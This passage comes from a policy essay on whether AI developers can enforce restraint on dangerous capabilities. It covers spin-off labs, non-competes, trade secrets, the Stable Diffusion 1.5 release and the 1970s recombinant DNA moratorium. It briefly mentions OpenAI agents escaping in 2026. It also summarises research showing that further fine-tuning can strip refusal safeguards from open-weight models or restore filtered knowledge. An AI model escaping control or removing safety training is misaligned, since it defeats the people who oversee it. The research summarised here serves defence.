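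In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that do not repeat the Charter's promise. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles*, concludes that the company will no longer step aside for a safer project. That may go slightly too far, since the new document does not explicitly repeal the Charter. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, expects periods in which OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before proceeding. This covers more situations than the old promise because it doesn't require a competitor to be ahead, but it is vaguer and includes no numerical trigger or commitment to stop competing.

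### Sutskever, Murati and the neolabs

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence the next month. The company describes safe superintelligence as its only goal and product, and says it will advance capabilities while keeping safety ahead of them. It raised $1 billion within four months and was later reportedly valued at $32 billion. Singh reports in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* that Nvidia then invested another $5 billion, bringing the total to $8 billion.

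Murati left OpenAI in September 2024, apparently on good terms, and launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. She took about 20 former OpenAI employees with her, according to Verdict, including her chief scientist, John Schulman, and her chief technology officer, Barret Zoph. The company raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion before it had a product. Its first product, Tinker, lets developers fine-tune existing language models.

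Neither Sutskever nor Murati clearly left to escape a restraint. Sutskever says he left to work on safety, and Murati has not said publicly that she left because OpenAI had blocked something. Their fundraising is still relevant to founders who do leave for that reason. In 2021 Character.AI's founders had to build and launch a chatbot with $43 million. Three years later Sutskever raised more than 20 times as much with no product and no plan to sell one soon.

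Many others have followed. The Economist counted 29 neolabs that had started over two years and raised $23 billion between them, an average of about $790 million each. Singh reports that slightly more than half had published any code and fewer than 35% had a commercial product. This makes them hard for outsiders to monitor, because an assessor can test a product on sale, but a company that only does research may show the public nothing for years. Most of the 29 probably cannot afford the largest training runs, but they could still develop a training method that larger companies adopt.

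Neolabs also have trouble keeping their people. Daniel Gross, a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence, left for Meta in June 2025, after Meta tried and failed to buy the company. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, went to Meta that October, and Zoph and another co-founder, Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026. Verdict attributes the losses largely to the pay that bigger companies can offer. If Safe Superintelligence held back a model on safety grounds, the people who built it could take what they knew to a company that wanted to release it, just as they could at OpenAI or Google.

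### Researchers who push for restraint

Researchers have also used their bargaining power to make their employers more cautious. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes a small group of elite researchers who have clashed with executives at OpenAI and other developers over safety and regulation. The best-paid have received packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and their employers let them criticise company strategy in public. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep such researchers.

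OpenAI's staff say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. It recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, very late in the process, a bill on independent audits in California. Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. At Anthropic, several employees publicly endorsed the concerns of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned and attacked the company's safety practices.

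It is hard to say how much of this the researchers caused. OpenAI told Curi that its policy positions depended on what it saw in its own technology, and the escapes of its agents in 2026 could have changed the minds of researchers and executives at the same time. Curi's examples also mostly concern lobbying and legislation, and in none of them did researchers force a developer to stop a particular project. There are also limits to what OpenAI will tolerate from its researchers. In October it dismissed three who worked on safety and alignment over their handling of sensitive information.

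Still, the events of 2023 and 2026 suggest that a safety process is much stronger when the scarce researchers support it. In 2023 they sided with Altman, and the board could not enforce its decision. If a chief executive overruled the safety process in 2026 and enough senior researchers objected, they might reverse that decision in the same way. But their views could change, and a developer can influence them through hiring. A process that depends on the goodwill of a few dozen well-paid people can also do little to stop them if they want to go ahead.

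### Non-competes

A non-compete clause bars an employee from joining or founding a competitor for some time after leaving. It protects the employer's customer relationships, confidential information and investment in training staff. It would be the most direct way for a developer to stop a spin-off.

California's rule against non-compete clauses, which also covered Character.AI's founders, dates from 1872 and has narrow exceptions, such as for someone selling a business. Since 2024, state law has also treated non-competes as unenforceable wherever the employee signed them and let workers sue employers who try to impose them. The US Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most non-competes nationally in 2024, but a court in Texas struck down the rule and the agency dropped its appeal in 2025.

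British courts will enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than is reasonably necessary. In practice, this often limits non-competes to six months, or up to a year for senior staff. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some AI researchers at Google DeepMind, which is based in London, had non-competes of up to 12 months, and that some of them were paid for the whole period without working. Google said it used the clauses selectively, given the sensitive nature of the work.

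Much of what an AI researcher knows about current methods will be out of date after 12 months away, so a British non-compete could delay a spin-off and reduce the head start that its founders get from their old employer. But it would do so whether the founders had left to release a dangerous model or to do harmless research with a competitor's software. The employer can also waive the clause in exchange for money or a licence, and a court would not consider whether the waiver was safe.

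Michigan provides an unusually good test of how much non-competes matter in other industries, because it began to enforce them almost by accident. In 1985 its legislature repealed an old statute as part of a reform of competition law, apparently without noticing that the statute contained the state's ban on non-competes. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) used patent records to compare how often inventors changed employers in Michigan and in states that still did not enforce the clauses. After the repeal, inventors in Michigan became about 8% less likely to change jobs, relative to those in the other states. The fall was larger for inventors with narrow specialisms or with skills mainly useful to one employer.

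An 8% effect would not have saved OpenAI's board. The researchers most likely to lead a spin-off may also find it easiest to move. *Regional Disadvantage?* (2015), a later paper on the same reform by Marx, Singh and Fleming, found that enforcing noncompetes drove inventors from Michigan to states that did not enforce them, and that the effect was strongest for those whose work had the most impact.

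*Screening Spinouts?* (2018), by Starr, Balasubramanian and Sakakibara, measured how the enforcement of non-competes affects new companies. It used linked records of American employers and workers to identify founders who stayed in their old employer's industry, and compared states with stronger and weaker enforcement. Where enforcement was one standard deviation stronger, a typical difference between states, there were roughly a third fewer of these spin-offs, but those that did form were larger and more likely to survive. Founders who went into a different industry, and so had no reason to fear a non-compete, showed no such pattern.

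Cutting the number of spin-offs by a third would matter under the simple model of the unilateralist's curse. If each spin-off had a 10% chance of wrongly releasing something harmful, the chance that at least one did so would be 47% with six spin-offs and 34% with four. The benefit in AI would probably be smaller, because enforcement seems to deter the weakest founders, who could never have afforded to train a frontier model. A founder offered a billion dollars can hire good lawyers or wait a year.

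### Non-disparagement and equity

OpenAI had a contractual hold over people who left, but used it to stop them from criticising the company. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it. The terms also forbade them to reveal that the promise existed. Anyone who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign. He said his equity had made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

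Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the provision. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from the non-disparagement terms, except where the company had also promised not to disparage them.

Non-disparagement terms protect a company's reputation. A former engineer who signed them could still have founded a competitor and released a dangerous model, as long as he didn't disparage OpenAI. The terms would also have made a safety restraint harder to enforce, because former employees are among the few people who know when a developer has broken its own rules, and they can usually speak more freely than current staff.

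In theory, a developer could put equity to better use by cancelling the shares of anyone who released a restrained capability elsewhere. In California that would probably fail for the same reason as a non-compete. The state's Supreme Court decided in 1965 that an employer could not cut off a former employee's pension for joining a competitor. Sutskever's case shows how little equity restrains a founder in practice. He runs a competing company and still owns OpenAI shares that he valued at about $7 billion in his testimony. Unvested shares give an employer more influence, but Curi notes that developers have been offering researchers more favourable vesting schedules to attract them.

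### Trade secrets

Trade-secret law is the strongest legal tool a California developer has against a spin-off. It protects information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, if the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Weights, unpublished training methods and data recipes can all qualify. An employer can sue someone who improperly takes or uses a trade secret, and a court can order that person to return it, stop using it and pay damages.

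Trade secret law does not cover everything a researcher knows. General skill and experience belong to the employee, and anyone may use a method they have discovered independently. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a court cannot bar a person from taking a job merely because of what they know. The court needs evidence that they are likely to misuse specific secrets.

Musk's company xAI has tested these limits against OpenAI. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its chatbot, Grok, before accepting a job at OpenAI. Within days Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred him from working on generative AI there. The following month xAI sued OpenAI itself, claiming that OpenAI was hiring xAI's staff to get xAI's secrets. Lin dismissed that complaint in February 2026 but let xAI file an amended version. She found that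 xAI had made allegations about its former employees but had not adequately alleged misconduct by OpenAI, such as encouraging them to take secrets or using what they took.

Under the two rulings, a court will act quickly against a person who seems to have copied files, and even bar him from certain work for a while, but it will not stop a company from benefiting from the people it hires. The founders of Anthropic and Character.AI mostly needed their own knowledge, so a careful spin-off founder who copies nothing has little to fear from the courts.

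A developer could still sue for safety reasons if a former team had taken its method for producing a dangerous capability. The court would ask whether the information was secret and valuable, and whether the defendants had acquired it properly. The danger to the public might affect how urgently the court acted, but it would not give the developer a claim. If the team had worked out the same method independently, the developer would lose, however dangerous the method was. The developer could also settle at any point, perhaps by selling the spin-off a licence.

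Secrecy law can also hinder monitoring. The 2016 statute protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected breach of the law. It does not give the same protection to someone who tells an outside safety assessor that a company has broken its own voluntary policy.

### Founders who left to be more careful

All these tools apply to careful founders as well as careless ones, and a developer can hardly be trusted to use a non-compete only against people less careful than itself. If OpenAI had been able to enforce a two-year non-compete, Amodei and his colleagues could not have started Anthropic until late 2022, and the first Responsible Scaling Policy might have appeared much later or not at all. Stronger contracts would also have given OpenAI's management more power over Sutskever, Kokotajlo and anyone else who thought the company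 was taking too many risks.

The objection is good, but its strength depends on how much the careful founders influence everyone else. In the earlier example of a developer with a 10% chance of error and a stricter newcomer with a 5% chance, adding a careless spin-off with a 20% chance raises the risk that at least one of them goes wrong from 14.5% to about 32%. Stopping only the careless spin-off would remove most of the added risk. The stricter newcomer would still add some, unless it made the original developer more careful.

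Anthropic has probably had some influence of that kind, since other developers adopted safety frameworks after it did. But its chatbot also seems to have prompted OpenAI to rush out ChatGPT, and its competition has added to the commercial pressure on everyone. It is hard to know which effect is larger. Founders' stated motives do not help much, because almost everyone who starts an AI company says it will be safer than the alternatives.

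A better restraint would apply to the capability and leave people free to change jobs. If nobody could release a certain kind of model before it passed certain tests, founders would gain nothing by leaving to avoid the tests, and those who left to be more careful would lose very little because they would want to run the tests anyway. An employer cannot create such a rule by contract, since it would have to bind investors, new colleagues and competitors who never signed anything. The rule would have to come from a public authority or an agreement among all the companies able to build the model.

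## Copies of released models: Stable Diffusion 1.5

Founders who leave a developer usually have to train a new model, but anyone who downloads open weights already has one. The makers of Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in August 2022, could do little to control copies of it, partly because they disagreed among themselves. That October Runway, a New York company that makes AI tools for video, published version 1.5 while its partner Stability AI was still holding it back. Stability asked for the model to be taken down, then withdrew the request. Many users rejected Stability's own later versions, which had stronger safeguards.

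### Three partners and no agreed rule on release

Stable Diffusion turns a written description into a picture. It starts with random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the text. It works on a compressed form of the image, so it can run on an ordinary gaming computer. Björn Ommer's research group, CompVis, developed this method at Heidelberg University before moving to LMU Munich. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* credited Patrick Esser of Runway and Robin Rombach, a member of Ommer's group who later joined Stability, with leading the project.

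Stability mainly supplied the computers. The Munich group's model was trained on the company's servers, according to Time Machine's *Revolutionizing AI*. Ommer later complained that Stability had taken too much credit. PetaPixel's *‘So Many Things Don’t Add Up’* (2023) quotes him saying the company "jumped on this wagon only later on". Emad Mostaque, Stability's chief executive, replied that it had always described itself as a collaborator.

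A company that supplies compute has a lot of influence before a model is trained and much less afterwards. Stability could have made its help conditional on a written agreement about who would release each version and when, but it seems not to have done so. In *Emad Mostaque*, a Weights & Biases interview from November 2022, Mostaque said he wanted more structure in such collaborations, so that everyone would know when a model was due for release and what to do about ethical concerns. He also said that Stability's own researchers had contracts allowing them to publish anything they created unless both sides specifically agreed otherwise. So even without Runway, Stability would have had trouble withholding a model that its builders wanted to release.

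### October 2022

Stability had been promising version 1.5 for weeks, according to users who were waiting for it. Meanwhile, the company had come under political pressure. Anna Eshoo, a member of Congress from Silicon Valley, wrote to the White House about the first release. In her letter, reproduced by Vote Smart, she said that people had used the model to make pictures of violently beaten Asian women and pornography of real people. She also quoted a message in which Mostaque told users who wanted to make offensive images to do it on their own computers.

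Daniel Jeffries, then Stability's chief information officer, wrote in a blog post that October that the company was waiting because regulators and the public had asked it to do more to prevent illegal and harmful uses. Some of the staff were also uncomfortable. Mostaque told Weights & Biases that after the August release the team had discussed the matter and decided to publish no more models that could produce sexual content. He said most people were fine with the decision, but some were unhappy.

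Runway put version 1.5 on Hugging Face on 20 October, and Stability asked the site to remove it. In the public discussion *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face staff member julien-c announced the request and said that Stability had called the model a leak of its intellectual property. Hugging Face left the model up but marked the page as disputed. It said that it knew of no agreement between the two companies and asked both to explain themselves in public while it waited for a formal legal request.

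Runway's chief executive, Cristóbal Valenzuela, replied in the same discussion that there had been no breach. He said the new version continued research that Runway and the Munich group had already published, and that the original licence allowed its release. He also thanked Stability for its "compute donation". Stability's lawyers soon withdrew the request, and Hugging Face closed the discussion.

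Runway's decision resembles the unilateralist's curse. Any partner with a copy of the file could publish it, and the one least worried about the consequences did. But Runway may have judged the added risk correctly. Version 1.4 was already public, was trained on the same kind of data, and had a safety filter that users could switch off. Withholding 1.5 would have denied people a somewhat better model, but they could still have used 1.4 to do most of what Eshoo had complained about.

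### Which claim could have stopped it

Stability's best chance of delaying the release would have been a contract. If Runway had promised to keep the weights confidential, or to publish them only with Stability's consent, a court could have ordered it to wait. An anonymous commenter in the Hugging Face discussion alleged such a promise, but neither company has made one public. Stability's quick withdrawal of its takedown request suggests that it had no strong contract claim.

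A copyright claim would have been harder, because it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights, since a computer calculates them. Stability would also have had to show that it owned the rights, although the lead developers worked elsewhere and its own main contribution was computing time. A trade-secret claim would have raised the same doubt about ownership and required Stability to show that Runway owed it secrecy.

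Another commenter overstated the case by arguing that nobody could steal version 1.5 because it was a modified copy of version 1.2, whose licence let everyone copy and change it. The licence allowed people to share modified versions but did not require them to, so a developer could keep an unpublished version to itself. Still, version 1.2 was public, and anyone with enough compute could have continued its training and released the result. If Stability had won a court order against Runway, it would probably only have delayed the release of a similar model.

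Stability delayed the release at least partly for safety reasons, but it had to ask for the model's removal on the ground that it owned the model.

### Safer versions that users did not want

Stability released version 2.0 about five weeks after Runway's release. Stability had filtered sexual images out of the training data, and Fortune (2022) reports that the new model made it harder to produce pornography or pictures of celebrities, and no longer responded to requests for a particular artist's style. Many users were disappointed, both because of the filtering and because Stability had replaced the component that interprets text. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected* describes this replacement as the most important change. People who had learned to write prompts for the old version had to start again.

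The same dispute returned in June 2024 with Stable Diffusion 3, which drew human bodies so badly that users joked about it. 404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever* describes a widespread belief that Stability caused the problem by removing sexual images from the training data. Stability had confirmed the filtering, but nobody outside the company has shown that it caused the bad anatomy. Justin Maier, who runs Civitai, a large site for sharing modified image models, made the same complaint about an earlier filtered version.

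Users who disliked the new versions could stay with the old one. By the time Runway's page disappeared, version 1.5 had about 10,900 likes, and thousands of modified copies specialised in particular styles, people or subjects. According to Mostaque, one popular way of making such copies, by teaching the model a new face or style, needed 48 gigabytes of graphics memory when it first appeared. Three weeks later, volunteers had reduced that to eight, which many home computers have.

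Many of these copies are harmless, but some are not. Civitai bans sexual images of children and non-consensual sexual images of real people. 404 Media nevertheless found that the site made it very easy to download and combine models for making such images of real people. It also found that some users had tried to generate images that Civitai's cloud provider thought could count as child pornography.

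In December 2023 David Thiel, of the Stanford Internet Observatory, confirmed that LAION-5B contained more than 1,000 links to verified child sexual abuse material, according to Cybernetic Forests' *LAION-5B, Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the Original Sin of Generative AI*. LAION-5B is the public collection of 5.8 billion image links from which version 1.5's training images came. Stable Diffusion was trained on a filtered subset of about two billion, so it is unclear how many of the abuse images were used to train the model. Thiel recommended that sites stop distributing models based on version 1.5 where feasible, unless someone had added safeguards.

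Openness also helped Thiel find the problem. He could examine LAION-5B because it was public, while outsiders can't search the private collections that closed developers use. Ommer defended the open release by arguing, in ELLIS's *Our societies needed to be prepared for synthesized images*, that the public had to get ready for fake pictures that look real. These are good reasons to publish a dataset or a weak early model. They are less persuasive for a model with a known and serious misuse, because nobody can take it back once it is released.

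Stability failed to get Runway's page for the model removed in 2022, when there were few copies. Runway took the page down by choice in August 2024, for reasons that are not clear. By then the takedown made little practical difference, because anyone who wanted the model could still get it. PromptLayer's *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive* describes a replacement copy, kept by another organisation, that is identical to the original file.

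### Licences that follow the model

The developers released Stable Diffusion under an OpenRAIL licence, which lets people use, change and sell the model but forbids certain uses, including exploiting children, harassing people and spreading false information to harm others. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* described the licence as permissive and focused on ethical and legal use.

The restrictions are also meant to apply to modified copies. If Anna downloads the model, trains it on new pictures and gives the result to Ben, she may choose her own terms for her version, but they must include the same list of forbidden uses, and she must give Ben a copy of the licence. If Ben changes the model again and passes it to Carla, he has the same duties. In principle, everyone in the chain has agreed to the restrictions, though some of them may never have heard of Stability.

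In practice such a licence is hard to enforce. Brooks (2023), Stability's head of public policy, told a Senate committee in *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* that the developer of an open model may have no financial or contractual relationship with the people who adapt it. In a later statement, Brooks said that developers had downloaded Stability's models more than 100 million times. No company could monitor that many copies, especially when many run on private computers with no connection to the developer.

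There is no well-known case of a developer suing someone for breaking these licences' use restrictions. Users have also ignored milder terms. Under the version 1.5 licence, they are meant to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the model. Complying would have moved them to Stability's filtered releases.

Licences restrain businesses better than individuals. Stable Diffusion 3's new terms worried companies that had built on earlier versions, because they might have to pay fees or delete models if Stability's owners changed. Five days after the release, Civitai temporarily banned the model and everything derived from it. Stability relaxed the terms the following month. Civitai feared the licence because it had a public address, investors and a business to lose. A safety restriction could have similar force if the developer made clear that it would sue websites that host prohibited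 versions. It would still not restrain someone who makes abusive images at home, for whom criminal law is a more serious threat than a copyright licence.

### Safeguards meant to survive modification

A developer that cannot control the people who have a copy of its model can try to make the model hard to misuse even after someone modifies it. The original Stable Diffusion was not built this way. Its safety filter was a separate program that checked each finished picture and replaced forbidden ones with a photograph of the singer Rick Astley. Anyone running the model on their own computer could turn the filter off without changing the weights.

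Training a model to refuse harmful requests puts the safeguard into the weights, but a small amount of further training can usually remove it. Researchers have tried to make refusals more durable, with mixed success. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2024) re-examined two leading methods and found that fairly small changes to the further training could defeat them. A safeguard that passes its inventors' tests may therefore still fail against someone who tries a different approach.

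Removing dangerous material before training seems more promising, since there is then no dangerous knowledge to suppress. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with language models of 6.9 billion parameters. They filtered out text that might help someone make biological weapons, which added less than 1% to the training compute, and compared the resulting models with otherwise similar ones trained on unfiltered text. The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous subject and did as well as the others on unrelated tests.

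The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the filtered models on relevant text. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, covering 300 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). That was more than ten times as much as the comparison models, whose safeguards were added after training, could resist. But the original training used about 550 billion tokens, so even the longest attack used only about 0.05% as much text. An attacker with more money could train for much longer and still use well under a third of the original training compute, the threshold at which European Union guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as its provider.

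*Deep Ignorance* also found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it in the prompt or the model can look it up with a search tool. Filtering therefore helps most against people who lack the information and can't easily find it. It is also unlikely to work equally well for every capability. Stability's filtered image models are a discouraging precedent, because pictures of naked people are easy to collect and users could train the models on them to restore nudity. Detailed text on biological weapons is much harder to find. Filtering would not help much with hacking, because the dangerous skill is close to ordinary programming.

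A developer can also make and test a modified copy itself before releasing a model. Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as it could make it in biology and cybersecurity, and judged that the result stayed below the "High" threshold of its Preparedness Framework. Stability AI's testing of Stable Diffusion 3 was narrower. The company says that it worked with a British police unit before the release and that nobody could get the model to produce child abuse images. That result applies to the model Stability released, but users may be running a version that someone else has changed. OpenAI's kind of test is more useful for open weights, provided that the company is willing to cancel the release if the result is bad.

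### How long closed developers can hold out

The release of Stable Diffusion itself made another company's restraint less effective. OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, a leading image generator, in April 2022 and let people in gradually, with filters and a waiting list. Four and a half months later, Stable Diffusion became available to everyone, with a filter that users could remove. OpenAI dropped its waiting list about five weeks after that. OpenAI had already been widening access, but the list no longer kept capable image generators from the public.

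The interval is still about the same. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. If every closed developer agreed to hold back a new capability, the restraint could work for the whole of a six-week delay. During a year-long delay, people could probably get something similar from an open model after four months, so the remaining eight months would achieve much less. Anthropic's delay in releasing Mythos was about as long as the average lag.

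Four months is an average for general ability, and a particular capability may take longer to copy. The lag also depends partly on whether closed developers release their models, because developers of open models can learn from a released product, for example by training on its answers. They may take longer to match a model that nobody outside the company can use. If a closed developer normally tests a finished model internally for two months before releasing it, a four-month lag after release puts open developers about six months behind the finished model.

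A halt in development is harder to sustain than a delayed release. If closed developers stopped improving their models while open ones continued at their previous speed, the gap would close in about four months. The actual time would probably be somewhat longer, because the open developers would have no new closed models to learn from. After that, the closed developers would have to accept falling behind or persuade the open developers to stop too.

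Four months can still be valuable if someone uses the time. A developer that finds its model can break into common software could warn the software's makers so they could fix the flaws before anyone could use an open model to find them. Victims of fake pornographic pictures made with image generators had no comparable fix. Their protection depended on keeping the capability away from people who would abuse it, which was no longer possible by October 2022.

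## The recombinant DNA rules of the 1970s

AI developers that hold back a capability have no authority over the people who publish open models. Biologists faced a similar problem in 1974, when some of them asked everyone in their field to stop certain genetic experiments before anyone knew how dangerous they were. Everyone seems to have complied, and the main US funder of medical research then turned the agreement into rules. Later, a university team broke the rules (at first by mistake), a doctor broke them on purpose, and a new company worked outside them. The case is good evidence of how well scientists respected a restraint, but because the experiments proved much safer than people had feared, it is not evidence of what would have happened if a single breach could have caused a disaster.

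### The moratorium and Asilomar

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different sources, often different species. They usually put it into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply and can sometimes use it to make a protein such as insulin.

Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, was one of the first to hold back from a recombinant DNA experiment. He had proposed joining DNA from a monkey virus to a virus that infects bacteria and putting the result into bacteria. His student Janet Mertz described the plan at a course in 1971, and Robert Pollack, an instructor, telephoned Berg to talk him out of it. The worry was that the bacteria might copy and spread harmful genes, according to Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a history written for a US bioethics commission in 1997. Berg dropped the experiment. By 1973 Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San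 Francisco (UCSF) and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had found a practical way to copy genes in bacteria, and other laboratories were planning to use it.

*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, July 1974) asked scientists worldwide to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The usual laboratory bacterium, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut and can swap genes with bacteria that cause disease. The eleven signatories admitted that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated" and that the pause would delay some worthwhile research.

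Time's *Doomsday* found only one precedent for such self-policing, in 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues not to publish atomic data that Germany might use. Many biologists protested the moratorium, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls it "universally observed", and Cook-Deegan knows of no violation. It probably helped that the moratorium was narrow and temporary, and that Boyer and Cohen, who had as much to gain from the experiments as anyone, had signed the request for it.

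The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. The organisers invited 150 people, 60 of them from outside the United States. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that most of the work resume under precautions that matched the estimated risk.

| Estimated risk | Main precautions | Example |
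|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature |
| Low | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that produces a fine spray | Copying purified, non-toxic DNA whose function is known |
| Moderate | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in, bacteria that survive poorly outside the laboratory | Copying random pieces of DNA from mammals |
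| High | Air locks, showers, filtered or incinerated exhaust air, rigorously tested bacteria | Work where a modified organism could do severe harm |

The conference still wanted scientists to defer a few experiments, such as copying genes for toxins or DNA from highly dangerous germs. It also expected its estimates to be wrong, so it wanted precautions to be stricter at first and to change as people learned more.

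### Enforcement through grants

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules and issued its own guidelines in June 1976. NIH acknowledged in *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research* that the Asilomar recommendations would have permitted work under less strict conditions. The first version applied only to NIH-supported research, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). By 1980 the guidelines also covered recombinant DNA research that NIH did not fund, if the institution behind it received NIH money.

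Most of the checking was local. The scientist in charge of a project supervised its safety and had to report problems to NIH and to the institution's biosafety committee. Every year the committee had to certify to NIH that it had reviewed the laboratory's facilities, procedures and training. A national committee advised on new materials, and the NIH director had to certify them before use. NIH could suspend, end or attach conditions to a grant.

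In December 1977 NIH withheld recombinant DNA funds from Charles Thomas, a Harvard professor whose laboratory lacked the necessary certification (Dahl, 1977, *NIH Withholds DNA Research Funds From Professor Who Filed Late Form*). Thomas had sat on the committee that drafted the guidelines and openly called the dangers imaginary. An environmental group had used the Freedom of Information Act to discover that NIH had no formal agreement on file for his work. Investigators eventually concluded that his laboratory had followed the safety rules, and Cook-Deegan blames NIH, Harvard and Thomas for the paperwork muddle. The hold lasted five months. NIH could therefore stop a project quickly, without going to court or proving that anyone had done anything dangerous, but it could also punish a critic who had followed the safety rules.

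### The race to clone insulin

Diabetics in the 1970s injected animal insulin, which often caused allergic reactions. The Institute of Medicine's *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research* (1995) describes teams at Harvard, UCSF and the City of Hope National Medical Center that were trying to get bacteria to make human insulin. The UCSF team, under William Rutter and Howard Goodman, first tried to clone the rat insulin gene by putting it into bacteria that would copy it.

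To carry the gene into the bacteria, the team needed a plasmid, a small ring of DNA. By January 1977 NIH had certified only two plasmids for work with mammalian DNA. The team wanted to use a better one, pBR322, which two researchers in Boyer's laboratory had designed. That month the national committee approved pBR322 provisionally but asked for more data before the director certified it. Boyer phoned his laboratory with the news, and a colleague there phoned Axel Ullrich, a German researcher on Goodman's team who had been in the country for six months. Ullrich took the approval to mean that he could use pBR322, and he started work.

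The team learned of the mistake at a meeting on 4 February. It made no new clones after that but kept growing and examining the ones it had until at least 3 March. Ullrich confirmed on 2 March that he had the insulin gene, the first mammalian gene anyone had cloned.

In mid-March Rutter telephoned NIH's deputy director, DeWitt Stetten. Rutter later testified that he had handled the call so as to convey the breach without creating a need for formal disclosure. They agreed that the team would destroy the clones, and Ullrich said he did so on 19 March. He then repeated the work with another plasmid, pMB9, which NIH certified on 18 April. The team submitted its paper to the journal Science only three weeks later and did not mention pBR322 when it announced its success at a press conference in May.

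Goodman had meanwhile contacted the drug company Eli Lilly on 9 March. He met its staff five days later but would not say which plasmid he had used. On 15 March he called Genentech, a young company that Boyer had helped found, and wrote in his notes: "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet."

Gossip and professional rivalry exposed the breach. The chairman of UCSF's biosafety committee heard rumours from a technician in May, but the committee did not get the full story. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that scientists elsewhere wondered how UCSF had worked so fast when a Harvard group was taking much longer. On 9 September a reporter from Science telephoned the director of NIH's recombinant DNA office, who apparently had not known about the breach, although Stetten had known for almost six months. Science published its article three weeks later, and the Senate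 held hearings in November. UCSF and NIH investigated and took no further action.

The most damaging findings came in 1995, 18 years after the breach, when a federal judge decided a patent dispute between the university and Lilly. He found that the team had knowingly continued to use DNA from the pBR322 experiments and had presented the results in its paper and patent as work done with pMB9. He also found that Rutter had not been candid with the Senate. Rutter and Goodman testified that they had destroyed all the cloned DNA, but the judge did not believe them. He ruled that the university could not enforce the patent.

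An appeals court reversed that part of the decision in *The Regents of the University of California v. Eli Lilly and Company* (Lourie, 1997). The court accepted that the team appeared to have used pBR322, but held that breaking NIH's guidelines would not have mattered to a patent examiner. It upheld a ruling against the relevant patent claims for an unrelated reason. The team had gained time in an important race, and neither NIH nor the courts took away that advantage.

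NIH had some reason to be lenient, because tests had shown by May 1977 that pBR322, in weakened bacteria, was among the safest systems available. Following the rule meant that Ullrich had to switch to a less effective and less safe plasmid. Boyer had asked for certification in December 1976 and did not get it until July 1977, a delay of about seven months when the teams were competing day by day. Still, NIH could have required the team to disclose the breach in its paper. This would have been a small burden, and it would have shown other teams that they could not hide a violation and keep the credit.

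Secrecy may also have helped the guidelines to survive. Congress was considering much stricter controls in the spring of 1977, and Cook-Deegan thinks that news of the breach might have led it to pass a law. People at NIH as well as UCSF therefore had a reason to keep quiet.

### Genentech and the synthetic gene

Boyer signed the 1974 letter and co-founded Genentech two years later, while keeping his job at UCSF. Unlike the founders of Character.AI, he did not start his company because anyone had blocked his work. Genentech had private investors and no NIH grant, so NIH could not threaten to withdraw its funding.

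Genentech also chose a method that needed fewer precautions. It worked with chemists at City of Hope to build the DNA artificially instead of taking the insulin gene from human cells. According to The Clinical Times, the team made separate genes for insulin's two chains, put each into bacteria, collected the two products and joined them chemically. The chains contain 21 and 30 amino acids, each specified by three letters of DNA, so the coding parts of the two genes came to only 153 letters. Goeddel, Kleid and colleagues published the results in 1979 as *Expression in Escherichia coli of chemically synthesized genes for human insulin*. Human insulin became the first health product of recombinant DNA technology, according to Johnson in Science.

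The guidelines were strict about mammalian DNA mainly because a random piece might contain a hidden virus. Chemists know every letter of a gene they have built, so this was much less of a concern with synthetic genes, which fell under lighter rules. The earlier Asilomar statement by Berg and colleagues did not mention synthetic genes, but it made a similar distinction between purified DNA of known function and random fragments.

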